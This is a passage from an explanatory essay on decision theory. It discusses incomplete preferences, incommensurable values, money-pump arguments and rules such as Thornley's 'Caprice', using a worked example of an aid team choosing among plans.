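In the 1980s, the legal and moral philosopher Joseph Raz used this insensitivity to small improvements as a mark of incommensurable values. Ruth Chang has argued that such options can still be comparable, because they may be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. On either view, the aid team has no reason to rank A above C or C above A, and a dollar doesn't change that.

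The test works only if the team has made the comparison. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) treats a preference as a disposition to rank two options in a certain way if one were to compare them. On this view, a team that has never considered A and C together may already have a complete way of ranking them, just as a calculator has a method for adding numbers whose sum it hasn't stored.

Having several goals doesn't create gaps by itself, either. According to *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025), incommensurability is a relation between options, not between objectives. A shopper who wants both apples and oranges may be indifferent between a basket of three apples and four oranges and a basket of one apple and seven oranges, and still be able to rank every other pair of baskets. The team could likewise compare all its plans for the vaccines, the pump and the promise. There is a gap only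 if the team neither prefers one of two plans nor is indifferent between them.

The team's final choice may not show that it had a common measure all along. In *The Possible Incommensurability of Utilities and the Learning of Goals*, Edmonds considers someone who wants both income and love and has to choose between them. He argues that it is circular to infer a utility function from the choice and then use that function to explain the choice, unless the function also predicts what the person does elsewhere. He adds that chess players trade pieces against control of the centre at rates that vary from one position to the next. The chess example is weaker, because pieces and central squares both matter for winning, and a player who maximised the chance of winning would also change the rate with the position.

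The economist Robert Aumann worked out a utility theory for incomplete preferences in 1962. In an example Gustafsson takes from him, you prefer cocoa to a lottery between coffee and tea if coffee is likely, and you prefer the lottery if coffee is unlikely. There need not be an exact probability at which you switch, and over some range you may have no preference. Aumann showed that an agent who meets the other usual conditions can still have a utility function that gives a higher number to any option it prefers. But a higher number no longer implies a preference, because the function also assigns numbers to options the agent doesn't rank.

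One way to preserve the gaps is to use several utility functions and rank one plan above another only if it scores higher under all of them. Take the earlier values of 5, 4 and 3 units, with hours left unpriced. If the team is sure only that a unit is worth between $200 and $400, A ranks above B and E, and C above D, at every price in the range. The order of A and C depends on the price, so both are undominated. If the range is $200 to $2,000, E is also undominated. A wider range leaves more plans undominated. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) describes a similar result by Karni and Vierø, in which investors with more incomplete beliefs or tastes have a larger set of undominated portfolios.

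### The money pump

A money pump is a series of trades that leaves someone paying for what they could have kept for free. In Gustafsson's opening example, an academic prefers job contract A to B, B to C, and C to A. A dean charges $20 for each of three swaps, and the academic ends up with the original contract and $60 poorer. Cyclic preferences look irrational for this reason, and Gustafsson argues that incomplete preferences are irrational too.

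The simplest version needs two steps. The team has Plan A, which costs $100, and has no preference between A and C. Someone offers to replace A with C. The team doesn't think C is worse, so it may accept. Someone then offers to switch it back to A, now priced at $101. The team has no preference between C and A at this price either, so it may accept again. It then has the same plan it started with but pays a dollar more, although it knew about both offers from the start.

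Gustafsson accepts that nothing forces the team to lose the dollar, since it may just as well keep C. But he argues that the first trade is already a mistake. Accepting both offers is irrational, so accepting at least one of them must be. Accepting the second is not irrational, because by then A at $100 is gone and A at $101 is no worse than C, so accepting the first must be. Whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent does later, so the first trade is irrational even if the team later keeps C. In general, an agent should not trade an option for a choice between a worse version of it and something it doesn't prefer to that worse version.

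This precaution protects the team from the two-step pump, but it guarantees a loss in a longer one. In the longer pump, the team receives up to four offers, and the offers stop as soon as it accepts one of the first three.

| Offer | If the team accepts | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A at $101 | offer 2 |
| 2 | A at $102 | offer 3 |
| 3 | C at $450 | offer 4 |
| 4 | C at $451 | A at $100 |

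By refusing everything, the team would get A at its original price. But suppose it reasons backwards from the last offer.

At offer 4, it has no preference between C at $451 and A at $100, so it might choose either. At offer 3, it can have C at $450. Refusing might lead to C at $451, which is worse, and can't lead to anything it prefers, so it would accept as a precaution. Offer 2 is therefore a choice between A at $102 and C at $450, and again it might choose either. At offer 1, it can have A at $101. Refusing might lead to A at $102 and can't lead to anything it prefers, so it accepts as a precaution and pays an extra dollar for the plan it already had.

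### Remembering what you turned down

The argument relies on a principle that Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, under which the rationality of a choice depends only on what is still possible. A forum post, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, identifies this as the critical assumption. An agent that remembers its earlier options can follow a rule that Thornley defends, which is never to choose an option worse than one it has already turned down.

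Under this rule, the team in the two-step pump can swap A for C but will not take A back at $101. In the longer series, refusing offer 3 means turning down C at $450, so the team can't choose C at $451 afterwards and would end with A at $100. It also can't accept offer 2 after refusing A at $101. The team therefore knows from the start that refusing offer 1 will lead to C at $450 or A at $100. Neither is worse than A at $101, and A at $100 is better, so under precaution the team should now refuse offer 1.

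Thornley also argues that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences if the agent knows all the offers in advance. Suppose the agent turned down P and can now choose R or Q, which is worse than P. The rule excludes Q, which would go against the agent's preferences only if R were worse than Q. But then R would also be worse than P, and an agent that plans ahead would not have turned down P knowing that everything it could get instead was worse.

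Memory works better here than caution about trading. John Wentworth suggested that an agent with incomplete preferences should trade only for something it strictly prefers to what it has. This avoids both pumps, but Thornley points out a drawback in a comment on *Why Not Subagents*. Suppose the team can swap A for C and then C for A at $99. It doesn't prefer C to A, so under this rule it refuses the first swap and misses the chance to save a dollar. Thornley calls his own rule "Caprice" in the same comment.

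Gustafsson had already objected to rules of this kind in his book. By offer 4, the team can no longer get C for $450. That option was its reason not to plan on paying $451, and losing it is a sunk cost, so the team seems to have no reason left to refuse C at $451. Thornley replies that he is predicting how advanced artificial agents might behave, and that they can follow the rule whether or not rationality requires it.

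For people, the answer resembles Bratman's defence of sticking to a plan. The team doesn't prefer C at $451 to A at $100, so following the rule doesn't leave the team worse off by its own standards, and the habit protects it from paying extra. This makes the rule reasonable to follow, but it doesn't show that breaking the rule at offer 4 would be irrational, and Gustafsson denies that it would be.

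A second difficulty arises when the team doesn't know what is coming. Suppose it gives up A at $100 for C and then finds the road closed. It can now have A at $101 or stay at base, which it considers worse. The rule forbids both because both are worse than A at $100. Paying the extra dollar is sensible, but the rule needs an exception to allow it. Thornley's defence covers only agents who know the offers, and he blames losses in other cases on ignorance, not incomplete preferences.

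The rule may also gradually remove the gaps it is meant to protect. Once the team has turned down A at $100 in favor of C, it acts as if it preferred C to A at $101. Thornley accepts that an agent could eventually choose as if its preferences were complete, but only after it had turned down a wide enough range of options.

Wentworth and David Lorell make the related argument in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that agents with incomplete preferences will tend to make commitments that complete them. One member of the aid team might care mostly about pumps and another mostly about promises, with the team changing its plan only if both agree. On some days, a change would help the first member a lot and hurt the second a little, and on other days the reverse. If each vetoes every change that hurts them, both end up worse off over the month than if they had agreed in advance to accept small losses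 when the other gains a lot. With that agreement, the team could rank plans that it previously could not.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) presents theorems to show that incomplete preferences need not lead an agent to adopt a strictly dominated strategy. This answers the objection that gaps in an agent's preferences must leave it worse off, but the agent may still have reasons to close them. The two members in the example gain from their agreement because each can weigh a large benefit against a small cost. A team whose members can't make such comparisons has less to gain from a contract.

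These replies also require the agent's strict preferences to be transitive, but people's preferences may not be. *Ever since Ellsberg* finds departures from both completeness and transitivity in the same experimental data on choice under uncertainty. Most theories allow only one of these departures. Models that allow both are coherent in principle, but according to *Ever since Ellsberg*, nobody has yet put one into the form that standard theories of risk use, or tested one against data.

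### Choosing from the plans that remain

If incomplete preferences are acceptable, the aid team can simply pick one of its undominated plans. It could draw lots between A, B, C and E without putting a price on anything. But it might then draw the helicopter, whatever that cost. It also shouldn't draw lots again every day, or it may pay $600 to keep one promise and refuse to pay $200 to keep the next. (Choosing the plan that wins on more goals avoids the lottery, but can lead to a cycle.)

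A and E are unranked because E repairs the pump and A costs less. Adding a goal changes neither fact, so the plans stay unranked. The new goal can change that only if the team requires it or gives it priority over something else. If the team requires a working pump, it eliminates A, and if it also requires the vaccines and the promise, only E is left. The team then pays $4,900 more than it would for A, as if the pump were worth at least that much.

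A spending limit works in the opposite direction. If the team has only $1,000, it can't afford E, and the limit doesn't reflect what the pump is worth. If the team has $10,000 but sets the limit at $1,000, it is judging that the pump isn't worth an extra $4,900 and two hours. This caps the price it would pay for the pump, even if it never discusses the pump's value. The limit also leaves A, B and C unranked.

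The team can go further by asking the people affected which goals they prefer. Suppose the villagers would rather have the vaccines than the pump, other things being equal, and the people at home would rather have the promise kept than the pump. Doyle and colleagues define the first preference to mean that an outcome with the vaccines but no pump is at least as good as one with the pump but no vaccines, if the two are otherwise alike. A version of A that took four hours and cost $300, as B does, would therefore be at least as good as B. The real A is quicker and cheaper, so it is better than B. By the same reasoning, A is better than C, because C gives up the promise for the pump and costs more.

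The team has therefore used two simple rankings to eliminate B and C without putting a price on any goal. These rankings assume less than strict priority does, since the team hasn't said that the vaccines or the promise outweigh any amount of money. The team still can't choose between A and E, because ranking the three goals doesn't determine how many dollars the pump is worth. Asking the villagers how much they would pay for the pump would introduce a price, but their answers would also depend on how much money they have.

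It might be better to ask whether the pump can wait until tomorrow. If so, the team can deliver the vaccines today with plan A and repair the pump tomorrow with plan B. Together, the two trips take seven hours and cost $400, and everyone gets home by 18:00 on both days. This combined plan is better than C in every respect that still matters. It is also $4,600 cheaper than E, so the team would choose the helicopter only if it thought saving two hours was worth that much.
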